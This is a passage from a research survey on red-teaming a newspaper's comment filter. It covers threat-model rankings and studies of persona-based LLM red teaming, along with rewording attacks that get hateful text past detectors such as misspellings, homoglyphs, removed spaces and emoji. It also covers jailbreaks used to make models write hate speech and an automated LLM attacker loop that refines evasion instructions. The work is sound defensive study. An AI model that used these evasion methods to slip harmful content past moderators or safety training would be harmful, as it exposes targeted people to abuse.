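The next table ranks the rows for a newspaper in a country where courts restrict official demands for readers' data. A rank of 1 means the most likely path, the worst harm from a single incident, or the lowest cost to the attacker. The ranks are judgements that another team could reasonably dispute.

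| Actor | Likelihood | Harm | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1 | 5 | No attack |
| Lone harasser | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Person who wants an opponent silenced | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Organised campaign | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Official who wants a list of dissenters | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The official ranks ahead of the campaign on cost because a letter is cheap to write for someone who already holds the office.

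Ranks don't measure how far apart the rows are, so multiplying likelihood by harm, as in Canton Ferrer's formula, would give misleading scores here. The ordinary user and the official would both score 5, which would make a rejected comment as urgent as an arrest.

The team should instead look at what each row requires. The lone harasser should be the first attacker the team imitates, since the attack is likely, easy and fairly harmful. The ordinary user needs attention just as early, because even a low error rate affects many comments. If the site receives 5,000 comments a day and the filter wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, it rejects about 100 harmless comments daily. The official's path needs no test of the filter. The newspaper can remove the email addresses from the log before release and delete old entries every month. In a country where the police routinely demand such records,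 the official would rank much higher on likelihood, and the newspaper might do better not to keep a log.

### Whether structured imagining works

The security blogger jabenninghoff (2012) writes in *Threat Modeling* that "imagining the threats begets imaginary threats." He expects the guesses to be at best slightly better than chance, because people are bad at estimating risk.

Scandariato and colleagues had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to an online publishing system designed for newspapers. In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams. The average team found 21 correct threats, reported five incorrect ones and overlooked 39. Averaged across teams, precision was 81% and recall was 36%. Finding a correct threat took about 33 minutes, excluding write-up time. Teams that spent longer did not find significantly more.

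So most of the threats the students imagined were plausible, and their main problem was the threats they missed. They did not seem to realise how many they had missed. Even the 36% may overstate how many they found, because the researchers took the full list of threats from STRIDE's own catalogue, so a threat outside it could not count as overlooked. The plausible threats were also not necessarily real, since two of the researchers judged them and nobody checked them against later attacks.

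The participants were students, and professionals may do better. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) mentions a study in which 25 practitioners were very accurate when using a method taken from military strategy. But a team can be right about every threat it lists and still miss most of the others.

None of this shows that using a method works better than thinking without one. The closest evidence comes from the third year of Scandariato's study, in which four new teams wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Before using it, all four neglected how users prove who they are, even though their instructions told them to cover it. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that time out and monitoring of suspicious logins. Some of that improvement could have come from spending longer on the same system.

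Scandariato and colleagues summarise an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre in which 63 students tended to identify more threats with attack trees than with misuse cases. Karpati, Redda and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting*, found the same with practitioners in their own workplaces. But the practitioners' misuse cases drew more attention to threats from the early stages of development, so Karpati and colleagues recommend using both methods. A newspaper that hasn't yet decided whether to keep a log might learn more from misuse cases, even if it lists fewer threats.

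The comparison at Carnegie Mellon was larger, with more than 250 participants, from novices to professionals. Each team applied one method to an aircraft maintenance application or a drone system, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. Mead reports results for 13 teams using STRIDE, 23 using Security Cards and 17 using personae non gratae. Teams using Security Cards reported the most types of threat, but differed substantially in which ones they reported. Teams using personae non gratae reported a narrower range and had the most consistent results. STRIDE results varied greatly between teams. No method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats.

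Some methods also produced many threats that were not on the professionals' list, which was the standard for comparison. Mead says these could be false positives or "just unusual", and an unusual threat might be the most valuable kind for a red team.

*Hybrid Thread Modeling Method* (Mead, Shull and colleagues, 2020) therefore combines the methods. A group brainstorms with the cards, discards any persona who is unlikely or has no realistic way to attack, and then does a formal risk assessment. The order seems sensible, but there is little evidence that the combination works better than the separate methods. *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* (Mead, 2021) reports that the team tried it on a real, medium-sized project and could not draw general conclusions.

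### Personas in automated red teaming

All these experiments concerned ordinary software. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether personas help in attacks on an AI model. The researchers started with RainbowPlus, a program that uses a language model to rewrite hostile prompts according to a type of risk and a style of attack, and added a persona to the rewriting instructions. A political strategist and a historical revisionist served as "experts", with a motive and matching skills. A stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor served as ordinary users, described mainly by their background. In other runs, a language model invented new personas to suit each prompt.

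OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote the prompts, responded to them and judged whether the responses were unsafe. Each setting produced 2,000 prompts. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) then repeated the test on six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, still with GPT-4o as rewriter and judge. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that drew an unsafe response, and a diversity score, which is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

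| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Success, GPT-4o (2025) | Mean success, six models (2026) | Mean diversity, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | 18% | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 22.3% | 0.632 |
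| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas added to RainbowPlus in 2025 kept their early advantage across six models, and the invented experts combined a high success rate with more varied prompts. The two fixed ordinary users had also seemed to help at first, but across the six models they did slightly worse than no persona at all.

The historical revisionist's success is less impressive because this persona set requests in earlier eras, which was already one of RainbowPlus's attack styles. With only two fixed personas of each kind, it's also hard to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of a single persona that happened to work well. And the attacks tried to make chatbots produce harmful content, so they don't show that personas would help find hateful comments that a detector misses.

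Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive raises the success rate, while details such as age, job and family mostly add variety. The finding is preliminary but useful for the newspaper. "Wants the columnist to stop writing about his football club" probably helps a tester more than "male, 43, lives in Leeds".

### People unlike the team

A more basic objection is that a team can only imagine people like itself. The Defense Science Board warned military red teams about this in 2003, and the 2026 persona study by Deng and colleagues gives the objection some support. In that study, 11 practitioners who evaluate or red-team generative AI wrote their own personas without a template. Ten of them included themselves, often with their hobbies. One wrote about being an AI safety developer who likes rock climbing.

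Participants could also imagine other people, though some were unlikely. One invented Jake, a spy who spoke three languages and had posed as an English teacher in Moscow. Participants who wrote as "I" were more reluctant to pursue harmful content than those who wrote about someone else, and one said that it "felt too close and I kept pulling back". With only 11 participants, this is weak evidence, but writing the harasser as "he" takes no extra effort.

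A better remedy is to base personas on evidence about real people, as Mead did with Mike. The newspaper could use abusive comments that its moderators have removed and messages that its columnists have received. But these records cover only people who have already attacked and whom someone noticed.

Several teams could also work separately and combine their lists. If each team had a 36% chance of finding a given threat, independently of the others, three teams together would have about a 74% chance of finding it (1 − 0.64³). In practice the gain would be smaller, because teams with similar backgrounds tend to miss the same threats. Mead describes a study in which 108 students, in teams of three or four, wrote hostile personas for a drone system, and the researchers then merged the overlapping ones. The merged personas included a vengeful engineer, a bored and greedy pilot, an angry activist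 and a famous hacker who wanted recognition. They were fairly varied for one classroom, although all the students were taking information security courses.

Language models can easily supply hundreds of personas, but Deng and colleagues warn that these can be stereotypes and fall well short of real people's expertise and experience. In the run that used a stay-at-home mother persona, one of the phrases most typical of successful prompts was "mom discreetly". Such a persona may help vary an attack's wording, but it reveals little about what real mothers do online.

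Bringing in different people helps more when the team doesn't know a culture well. Microsoft's red team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English and found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people from diverse backgrounds to help design the tests, because what counts as harm also changes with politics and culture.

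The same applies within one newspaper, where the engineers would probably imagine a harasser who knows a lot about filters. The real harasser may know nothing about filters but a lot about the columnist, including which polite remark about her family would hurt most. The columnist is more likely than the engineers to think of that remark.

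## Fixed tests: hateful messages reworded to escape detection

When a filter rejects a harasser's comment, the simplest way for him to get around it is to reword the comment and post it again. A red team can imitate this on a much larger scale. It collects hateful texts that the detector catches, makes one kind of change to all of them and runs the detector on them again. The attack success rate is the share that now get through. Because the team chooses the texts and changes in advance, it can repeat the test on the detector's next version and compare the results. The team learns much less from a fixed test about people who revise a post after each rejection.

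A reworded comment succeeds only if the detector misses it and readers still find it hateful. Replacing a comment with unrelated, harmless text would evade the detector, but the result would no longer be hateful. People have to judge whether the hateful meaning survives, preferably people who haven't seen the original, because a garbled sentence is easier to read for someone who knows what it used to say.

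The choice of texts also affects the results, because almost any change will look like a successful attack if the detector barely catches the original text.

### Characters, words and sentences

Character changes involve misspelling words, replacing letters with digits or similar-looking symbols, or adding or removing spaces. They do the most damage to classifiers that recognise whole words. Such a classifier has a fixed vocabulary and treats everything outside it as the same unknown word, so it can't distinguish a misspelled slur from any other unknown word. Classifiers that use short, overlapping strings of characters are less affected, because many of those strings survive a misspelling. Many newer classifiers split unfamiliar words into familiar fragments, and they are probably less vulnerable than the whole-word type but more vulnerable than the character-based type.

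Word changes replace the words that most influence a detector's score with near-synonyms. In *HATEBENCH*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how much each word affected the scores of three detectors. The most influential words were often insults or the names of groups (which is also why detectors raise false alarms about harmless posts that mention those groups). Replacing such a word removes much of the evidence the detector relies on.

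An attacker can also leave the hateful words alone and add harmless ones. As Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) point out in *All You Need is "Love"*, adding hateful material to an ordinary message makes it hateful, but a hateful message need not become harmless when ordinary material is added. A classifier that weighs all the words together can easily mistake such a padded message for a harmless one.

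Sentence changes rephrase the whole text, usually with a language model. They can evade a detector that relies on familiar phrases, but they are also the most likely to lose the hateful meaning.

An LLM moderator can probably understand most misspelled words. The models Zhang and colleagues tested missed implied hostility, so polite paraphrases may be a bigger problem for them than misspellings. None of the rewording experiments below tested an LLM given a written policy.

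### The early attacks

In 2017 Hosseini and colleagues fooled Perspective by manually adding typos and stray punctuation and spaces to nine insulting sentences about climate change and American politics. The altered sentences received toxicity scores between 0.02 and 0.20. None of the nine attacked anyone for a protected characteristic, so this tested toxicity detection more than hate-speech detection.

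Gröndahl and colleagues tried the same sentences a year later. The unchanged sentences scored between 0.88 and 0.99. With the 2017 changes, they averaged 0.72, up from 0.14 in the original study, so Google had evidently updated the service. But a new attack, which removed the spaces and added one friendly word, lowered the scores of all nine sentences to 0.37 or less. Perspective labeled scores below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic.

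Most of the 2018 study concerned seven classifiers that Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt from four earlier papers. Their training data ranged from about 2,400 tweets to 116,000 Wikipedia comments. The table gives F1 for the hateful class before and after five of the six attacks. CNN+GRU and LSTM are types of neural network.

| Classifier | Training data | Before | Typos | Digits for letters | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Common words added |
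|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Characters, simple neural network | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Words, CNN+GRU | Tweets with known hate phrases | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Words, CNN+GRU | Racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
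| Words, CNN+GRU | Tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Words, LSTM | Racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Words, logistic regression | Tweets with known hate phrases | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

Removing the spaces broke all five word-based classifiers because it turns an entire comment into one unknown word. The two character-based ones lost only the information at the edges of words. Added words hurt classifiers of both kinds. They didn't hurt the last classifier because most tweets in its training data were offensive but not hateful, and common English words don't make a tweet look like one of those. When Gröndahl and colleagues removed the spaces and added the friendly word, the word-based classifiers' scores all fell to 0.01 or below, and the character-based ones' scores fell to 0.52 and 0.55.

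Gröndahl and colleagues also considered whether people could still read the altered messages. They made typos by swapping two letters inside a word and leaving the first and last in place, because psychologists had found that changes in the middle interfere least with reading. They conceded that removing the spaces makes a comment much harder to read, but thought readers would manage.

Retraining on altered examples restored most of the lost performance, except against the removal of spaces. A word-based classifier treats a comment without spaces as a single long word, so training on that comment helps only if somebody posts exactly the same one again. Switching to a character-based classifier helped far more against this attack than adding training data.

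Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, mainly altered the most toxic words, for instance by substituting similar-looking characters from other alphabets. They tested their attacks on Perspective and HateSonar, an open-source classifier, using 20,705 tweets from 2014 and 2015. Their best attack evaded detection for 86.8% of hateful texts. The paper's references and its account of Perspective suggest that the experiments date from around 2019 or 2020, so the figure is poor evidence about current detectors.

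They also defined evasion generously. A text counted as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.66, so a drop from 0.70 to 0.65 counted as an evasion. Perspective gave some heavily altered texts no score, and one of their measures counted those as evasions too. Those texts would get through on a site that publishes unscored comments, but not on one that holds them for a moderator.

### HateBench

Shen and colleagues tested whether detectors could recognise hate speech written by language models. They asked six models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to say something positive, neutral or negative about 34 identity groups. The groups covered race, religion, citizenship status, gender, sexual orientation and disability. The researchers used both ordinary requests and two jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Three of the researchers labelled the responses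 under the UN definition of hate speech. Excluding refusals, there were 3,641 hateful texts and 4,197 harmless ones.

They ran eight detectors on these texts before attacking any of them. TweetHate, an open-source classifier trained on tweets, had the highest F1, at 0.86. OpenAI's Moderation service scored 0.85, Meta's LFTW 0.83 and Perspective 0.82. The other four, HSBERT, BERT-HateXplain and two versions of Detoxify, scored between 0.73 and 0.79. Perspective's scores varied by group, from 0.67 for texts about gay people to 0.93 for texts about Christians.

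Perspective's F1 score fell from 0.88 on GPT-3.5's texts to 0.62 on GPT-4's, and much of that fall came from false alarms. Its accuracy on harmless texts fell from 82% to 46%. About 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Shen and colleagues cite the lower F1 score when they warn that detectors lose effectiveness on newer language models, but it does not show that GPT-4's hate speech was much harder to catch.

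The attacks started from 120 hateful texts that Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate had all caught. People then checked samples of the altered texts to see whether these were still hateful and still aimed at the same group. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of texts that the detector missed. The second is that share multiplied by the proportion that passed the human check, which gives a rough estimate of how often the attacks really succeeded.

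| Attack | Perspective | Moderation | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings (DeepWordBug) | 78% → 59% | 73% → 64% | 76% → 61% |
| Misspellings and synonyms (TextBugger) | 85% → 72% | 83% → 74% | 78% → 78% |
| Synonyms (PWWS) | 93% → 67% | 90% → 75% | 88% → 68% |
| Synonyms that fit the context (TextFooler) | 97% → 71% | 97% → 90% | 98% → 84% |
| The same, leaving group names alone | 85% → 81% | 96% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
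| Paraphrase by a language model | 82% → 29% | 94% → 42% | 83% → 33% |

The unrestricted TextFooler attack was the most effective against every detector by the usual measure. By the stricter measure, it ranked second to its own restricted version on Moderation and TweetHate, and third on Perspective, where TextBugger also did slightly better. The unrestricted version often changed the name of the targeted group, and without that name the text may no longer be hate speech, in which case the detector is right to let it through. A team that reports only what the detector missed would therefore misidentify the most dangerous attack.

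Paraphrasing looks weak by the stricter measure, but the paraphraser was BLOOMZ-3B, a small model that is now several years old. A better model might keep more of the meaning, or refuse to paraphrase hateful messages. The human checks covered only 30 original texts, so small differences between the second figures mean little.

The attack programs queried the detector repeatedly while they worked on each text, an average of 82 to 504 times for the character and word attacks and 11 to 19 times for paraphrasing. The harasser with one account would probably hit a posting limit long before that, so the results overstate what he could do with one change to one comment. Shen and colleagues also tested attacks prepared offline on a copy of the detector.

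### The 2026 replication

Becker, Jongen and colleagues repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (2026). They attacked three sets of 120 texts: the original set, a new random sample from the same collection, and a sample of newly generated texts. On the original set, nearly all the success rates for Perspective and TweetHate were within about two percentage points of the published ones. In all three sets, the unrestricted TextFooler attack remained the most effective against each detector.

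On the fresh sample, success rates against Perspective and TweetHate were about six percentage points lower on average. Misspellings, for example, got past Perspective 72% of the time and TweetHate 67% of the time, compared with 77% for both on the original set.

Becker and colleagues traced part of the problem to a threshold. The original study counted any score above 0.055 as a detection when choosing texts that Moderation caught, but used 0.37 to decide whether an attack had worked. A text that scored 0.36 therefore qualified as caught, although Moderation had already missed the unaltered version by the second threshold. Six of the 120 texts scored between the two thresholds. The published rates for Moderation correspond to whole numbers out of 114, so the attack programs seem to have skipped those six, but texts just above 0.37 would have stayed in and been easy to push below it.

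This can't directly explain the six-point drop, however, because the drop concerned Perspective and TweetHate, for which the original study used the same threshold at both stages. But the lenient threshold for Moderation may have let in milder texts that were also easier to disguise from the other two. The original set also contained fewer texts from jailbroken models than Becker and colleagues would have expected, 83% rather than 95%. The drop could also be partly luck, since six points is only about seven texts out of 120.

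Becker and colleagues report that the drop is statistically significant across 12 combinations of attack and detector. But all 12 used the same two sets of texts, so one unusually easy set could have raised every rate. The test is good evidence that the first set was easier than the second, but much weaker evidence of how an attack would perform on hate speech in general.

The newer version of Moderation, released in 2024, was slightly harder to fool. On the original texts, success rates fell for five of the six attacks. The largest drop, from 96% to 83%, was for the attack that leaves group names unchanged. This is encouraging because that attack is the most likely to produce text that is still hateful. The success rate of the unrestricted attack rose from 97% to 99%, but three of ten sampled successes failed the human check. Simple misspellings still worked 71% of the time.

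The models that write the text had changed more. Given the original prompts and jailbreaks, GPT-4 no longer produced any hateful texts, and neither did two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS. GPT-3.5 produced 455, down from 1,079, because one of the two jailbreaks had stopped working. Mistral-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, produced 1,253, more than any other. The refusals show that OpenAI's models resist two old, published jailbreaks, which is a fairly easy test, and a hate campaign could use Mistral-Instruct instead.

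On the newly generated texts, attacks remained about as successful as in the original study. However, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini labelled these texts instead of people. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of 900, and it most often erred by labelling harmless text as hateful. The new version of Moderation had the highest F1 on this collection, 0.89, which may be partly because OpenAI made both the detector and the labeller.

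### Testing one ability at a time

Rewording attacks test whether a detector still flags a hateful message when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't. The detector also has to distinguish messages that use similar words but mean different things. Lowering the threshold for flagging far enough would catch many misspelled hateful messages, but the detector would then also flag people who quote abuse to condemn it.

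HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, tests both. Its 29 functional tests are made up of short sentences that native speakers should find clearly hateful or clearly harmless. Each test isolates one ability, such as recognising a threat, a slur, or hate that refers to its target only by a pronoun. The researchers chose the abilities after reviewing earlier work and interviewing people from civil society groups, and had annotators check the sentences.

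Many of the tests come in contrasting pairs. In one pair, the first message uses a negative to express hate, for example by denying that a group deserves something, while the second negates a hateful statement to reject it. Other harmless cases use swear words without attacking anyone, mention a group neutrally, or direct abuse at an object. Most sentences have a gap for a group's name, so the team can swap groups and see whether the detector's answer changes.

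Average scores hide this kind of detail. Suppose a detector catches 95% of threats but also flags 80% of the sentences that condemn hate. Its engineers can infer that it flags the hateful phrase regardless of how the writer uses it. The leading research models of the time and two commercial models all had serious weaknesses, and this was a common one.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to other languages. It dropped the tests on reclaimed slurs and on slurs with an innocent second meaning because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. It also adapted the misspelling tests to Arabic and Chinese script. Multilingual HateCheck contains 36,582 cases in ten languages, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023).

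The most recent successor, *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), covers four Southeast Asian languages, Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The researchers translated 655 templates per language with help from language models and native speakers. Local experts chose which groups the tests cover, so the Thai tests include vulnerable workers and the Vietnamese ones include people living with HIV. Three native speakers checked each of 16,415 sentences, and the researchers kept the 13,579 on which all three agreed and in which none found a fault. They also ran an earlier suite for four languages of Singapore. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for four of the 12 models, without any extra training.

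| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese | Malay | Mandarin | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 | 85.9 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 86.0 |
| Google Gemini | 84.6 | 78.5 | 76.5 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 74.8 | 79.9 | 81.1 |
| Google Gemma | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 | 77.7 | 77.0 | 74.5 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek | 74.5 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 68.0 |

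OpenAI has since replaced o3 with stronger models, which may do better. Still, the best model's scores varied by nearly nine points between languages, even on short, unambiguous sentences on which three native speakers agreed. A company that tested only in Indonesian would overestimate how well the model performs in Thai.

The models did well on direct threats, slurs and hateful swearing. They did worst on sentences that quote or refer to hate in order to condemn it, and they also struggled with negated hate. HateCheck had exposed the same weaknesses five years earlier in much simpler models, so better language ability alone doesn't seem to remove them.

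Extra training on labelled social media posts raised Gemma's score by about 12 points in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, but lowered it by 12 in Mandarin. Ng and colleagues suspect that the training posts lacked the disguised spellings that appear in the Mandarin tests. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Singlish tests contain disguised spellings too.

A cheaper method used a language model to write new test cases from existing ones. It produced 19,802 sentences in the four new languages, but when native speakers checked 100 per language, only 72% met every criterion. Many tested the wrong ability, and in Indonesian the average score for matching the intended test was 0.47 out of 1. A red team can use such sentences to look for new failures, but it shouldn't infer much from a low score on "negation" if half the sentences may not test negation.

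The suite has no sentences that mix languages. Ng and colleagues call mixing a frequent evasion tactic in the region but leave it to future work. Facebook's contestants had found the same weakness in 2018, so a platform that operates in Manila or Jakarta would benefit from writing those tests itself.

Training a detector on the functional tests it fails can make it overfit, meaning that it learns the peculiarities of the test sentences. When Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) tried this with HateCheck in *Checking HateCheck*, what the models learned carried over mostly to tests of the same class, and their performance on ordinary hate-speech data fell. A team that wants to use the suite for both training and testing needs to keep some of the tests out of training.

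## Attackers who adapt to the classifier's answers

A fixed test ends with the detector's first answer to each text, but the newspaper's harasser can reword a blocked text and try again. If each new wording had an independent 20% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five would get through is 67%. Real attempts aren't independent. His chance is lower if every version contains a word that the detector always catches, and higher if he works out which word it is.

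His attack is a loop:

1. He writes a hateful comment.
2. He submits it.
3. He reads the verdict.
4. If the filter rejected the comment, he revises it in light of the verdict.
5. He checks that readers would still understand the hateful meaning, then submits the new version.

The attacker stops when a version gets through with its meaning intact, or when he gives up or runs out of attempts or accounts. How quickly he learns depends on what the classifier returns. He learns only that he failed if it returns a bare rejection, but a score also lets him see whether a change helped, and a written reason may reveal which phrase was flagged.

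A red team can run this loop with people or with language models. People are slow and expensive, but they can usually tell whether a sentence is still insulting. The attack programs in HateBench ran a narrow version of the loop, since each made only one kind of change.

### Build it, break it, fix it

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would mark as safe. They retrained the classifier on the messages that succeeded and sent the workers back to attack the new version. "Offensive" meant anything unsuitable for a friendly conversation with a stranger online, which is much broader than hate speech. In a sample of 100 messages from the first round, a quarter attacked a protected group.

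Workers could earn up to five points in a round and had two tries at each point. After the first round, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages in each of three rounds. They then showed workers part of a conversation, asked for an offensive reply and collected another 3,000 texts.

| Round | Messages that got through | Average points out of 5 |
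|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | 4.56 |
| 2 | 31.1% | 2.56 |
| 3 | 18.3% | 1.60 |
| Replies in a conversation | 76.8% | 2.89 |

Even a single retry made a large difference. In round 3, only 18% of messages got through, but workers earned 32% of the available points because they could try again after a failure.

The two figures for conversations are inconsistent. With two tries per point, a 76.8% chance of success per message should produce a score of about 4.7, and the same calculation comes close to the published scores for the other three rounds. Both figures still show that the retrained classifier was easier to fool in a conversation. A reply can be harmless on its own but cruel as an answer to a particular question, and the classifier was trained only on separate messages.

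Workers wrote differently when they had a classifier to beat. When Dinan and colleagues asked for offensive messages without one, 18.2% contained an obscenity. That share was 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third, and the attacks relied more on negation, figurative language and knowledge of the world.

The researchers also trained one classifier on the 3,000 messages written without a classifier to beat, and another on the 3,000 from the three adversarial rounds. On held-out attacks, the classifier trained on adversarial messages had an F1 of 67.6 out of 100, against 41.8 for the other. Since the two collections were the same size, this difference suggests that the kind of text mattered, not just the amount.

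However, retraining lowered the classifier's F1 on ordinary Wikipedia comments from 83.4 to 78.0. The retrained classifier caught slightly more of the offensive comments, but its precision fell from 85% to 71%, so it also flagged many more harmless ones.

### Learning from the worst

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to hate speech. Twenty trained annotators tried to get hateful texts past a classifier and to make it flag harmless ones. After each entry, they saw immediately whether the classifier had misclassified it. The first classifier they attacked had been trained on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets. Over four rounds, the annotators produced 41,255 entries, which make up the Dynamic dataset on which GPT-6 Sol later scored 0.90.

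From the second round on, half of the entries were small edits that reversed the correct label, for example by changing the target of an attack from a minority to the local council. Annotators wrote these without seeing the classifier's answers. In the last two rounds they also took inspiration from real hateful posts they found online, but had to change them substantially.

In the first round, a different annotator checked each entry. Experts reviewed the 1,011 disputed ones, and the team discarded 385 entries as entirely incorrect. In later rounds, three to five people checked each original entry that had fooled the classifier, and experts again settled disputes. This checking is essential because an annotator who mislabels a harmless text as hateful will seem to have fooled a classifier that answered correctly, and retraining on that text would make the classifier worse.

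The team also found that the classifier was learning the annotators' habits. It did well in round 2, but its performance dropped substantially when they tested it on texts by people whose work was not in its training data. They therefore took about half of each test set from such people. A company that uses the same three employees as its red team every year could easily overestimate how fast its detector is improving.

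The table shows how often entries fooled the classifier in each round.

| Round | All entries | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The overall error rate halved, but the share of hateful entries the classifier missed stopped falling after the first retraining. Later improvement came from fewer false alarms. In the final round, annotators got 44.5% of subtle or implicit hate past the classifier, compared with 18.3% of threats.

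These rates probably understate the progress, because the annotators became more skilled and their material more realistic. On a fixed set of round 4 texts, which allows a fairer comparison, F1 averaged over the hateful and harmless classes was 61 for both the original classifier and the one retrained after round 1. It rose to 75 after the second retraining and 76 after the third. Most of the gain came when the training data first included the small edits and a list of known weaknesses, which suggests that longer attacks alone would have achieved less.

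### Whether retraining carries over

On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 60% for the original classifier to 95% for the final one. The final classifier did about equally well on hateful and harmless sentences, so it had not started to flag everything. But Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that HateCheck was not a truly independent test, because the annotators in round 2 had worked from a list of known weaknesses that resemble the ones it tests. They also point out that a good score shows only that a model lacks particular weaknesses. Neither HateCheck nor the texts from the four rounds measure how well the classifier would do on ordinary comments.

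*Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) describes a German project that collected 10,996 entries in four rounds. Annotators fooled the classifier with 41.3% of the texts they typed in during the first round and 31.3% in the last. Retraining raised F1 by 18 to 20 points on the project's own test set and on the German version of HateCheck, but performance fell slightly on posts and comments from existing datasets. This trade-off is much better than the one Dinan and colleagues got, though the test data and classifiers were different.

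The German team also had an easy way to find false alarms. They ran the classifier on a million sentences from newspapers, which rarely publish hate speech. It flagged 8,056. Annotators checked 3,227 of these, starting with the ones the classifier was most confident about, and only 48 were hateful. The newspaper could do the same with its own archive before releasing its filter.

A new kind of evasion can undo much of the apparent progress. *Hatemoji* (2021) continued the experiment by Vidgen and colleagues with a stronger classifier trained on all four rounds of text. When annotators began to use emoji, they fooled it more than 60% of the time, a higher rate than in the first round. Retraining on about 2,000 entries with emoji cut the rate by 24 percentage points and barely affected performance on plain text. Another round cut it by only one more point. So a platform can repair a gap like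 this fairly quickly once someone has found it.

Research on question answering shows a similar limit. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers either to write questions that a model would answer wrongly or to write questions without a model. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions than models trained on the ordinary ones, but worse on a varied collection of other data.

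Those results may depend on stopping early. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) reports a 20-round experiment in which models judged whether one sentence followed from another. Ordinary training data worked better at first, but adversarial data worked better in the long term, especially when the researchers updated the target model after every round. Few red teams will have the budget for 20 rounds. A team that can afford only two or three should probably mix its attacks with many ordinary comments and measure performance on both.

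### An automated attacker

In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba replaced the human attackers with a language model. They started from 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The posts were split almost equally among five categories: advertising, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. Two moderation experts labelled each post and a third checked the result. The researchers then sorted the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar meanings and disguises.

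The program attacks a whole cluster at once, using one set of rewriting instructions for all its posts. In each round:

1. A rewriting model applies the instructions to every post in the cluster.
2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewritten post and gives a brief reason.
3. A comparison model reads the original and the rewrite side by side and rates from 1 to 5 how well the harmful meaning survives.
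4. A reflection model studies the verdicts, reasons and ratings, and proposes new instructions.
5. The program adopts the new instructions only if they raise the cluster's score.

This continues for 12 rounds. The attacker looks for a method that works on a family of posts, much as members of a hate campaign might share a method that worked for them. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, does the rewriting, comparing and reflecting. The researchers chose it because it was less cautious about such requests than the leading models.

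The score for instructions *s* on a cluster *X* is:

Score(*s*; *X*) = (1 / |*X*|) × Σ *bₓ* × *cₓ*

Here |*X*| is the number of posts in the cluster, and the sum runs over all of them. For each post *x*, *bₓ* is 1 if the moderator passes the rewrite and 0 if the moderator blocks it. The readability score *cₓ* is the comparison model's rating converted to a 0–1 scale as (rating − 1) / 4. Because the formula multiplies *bₓ* by *cₓ*, a rewrite scores 0 if the moderator blocks it or if the harmful meaning has disappeared.

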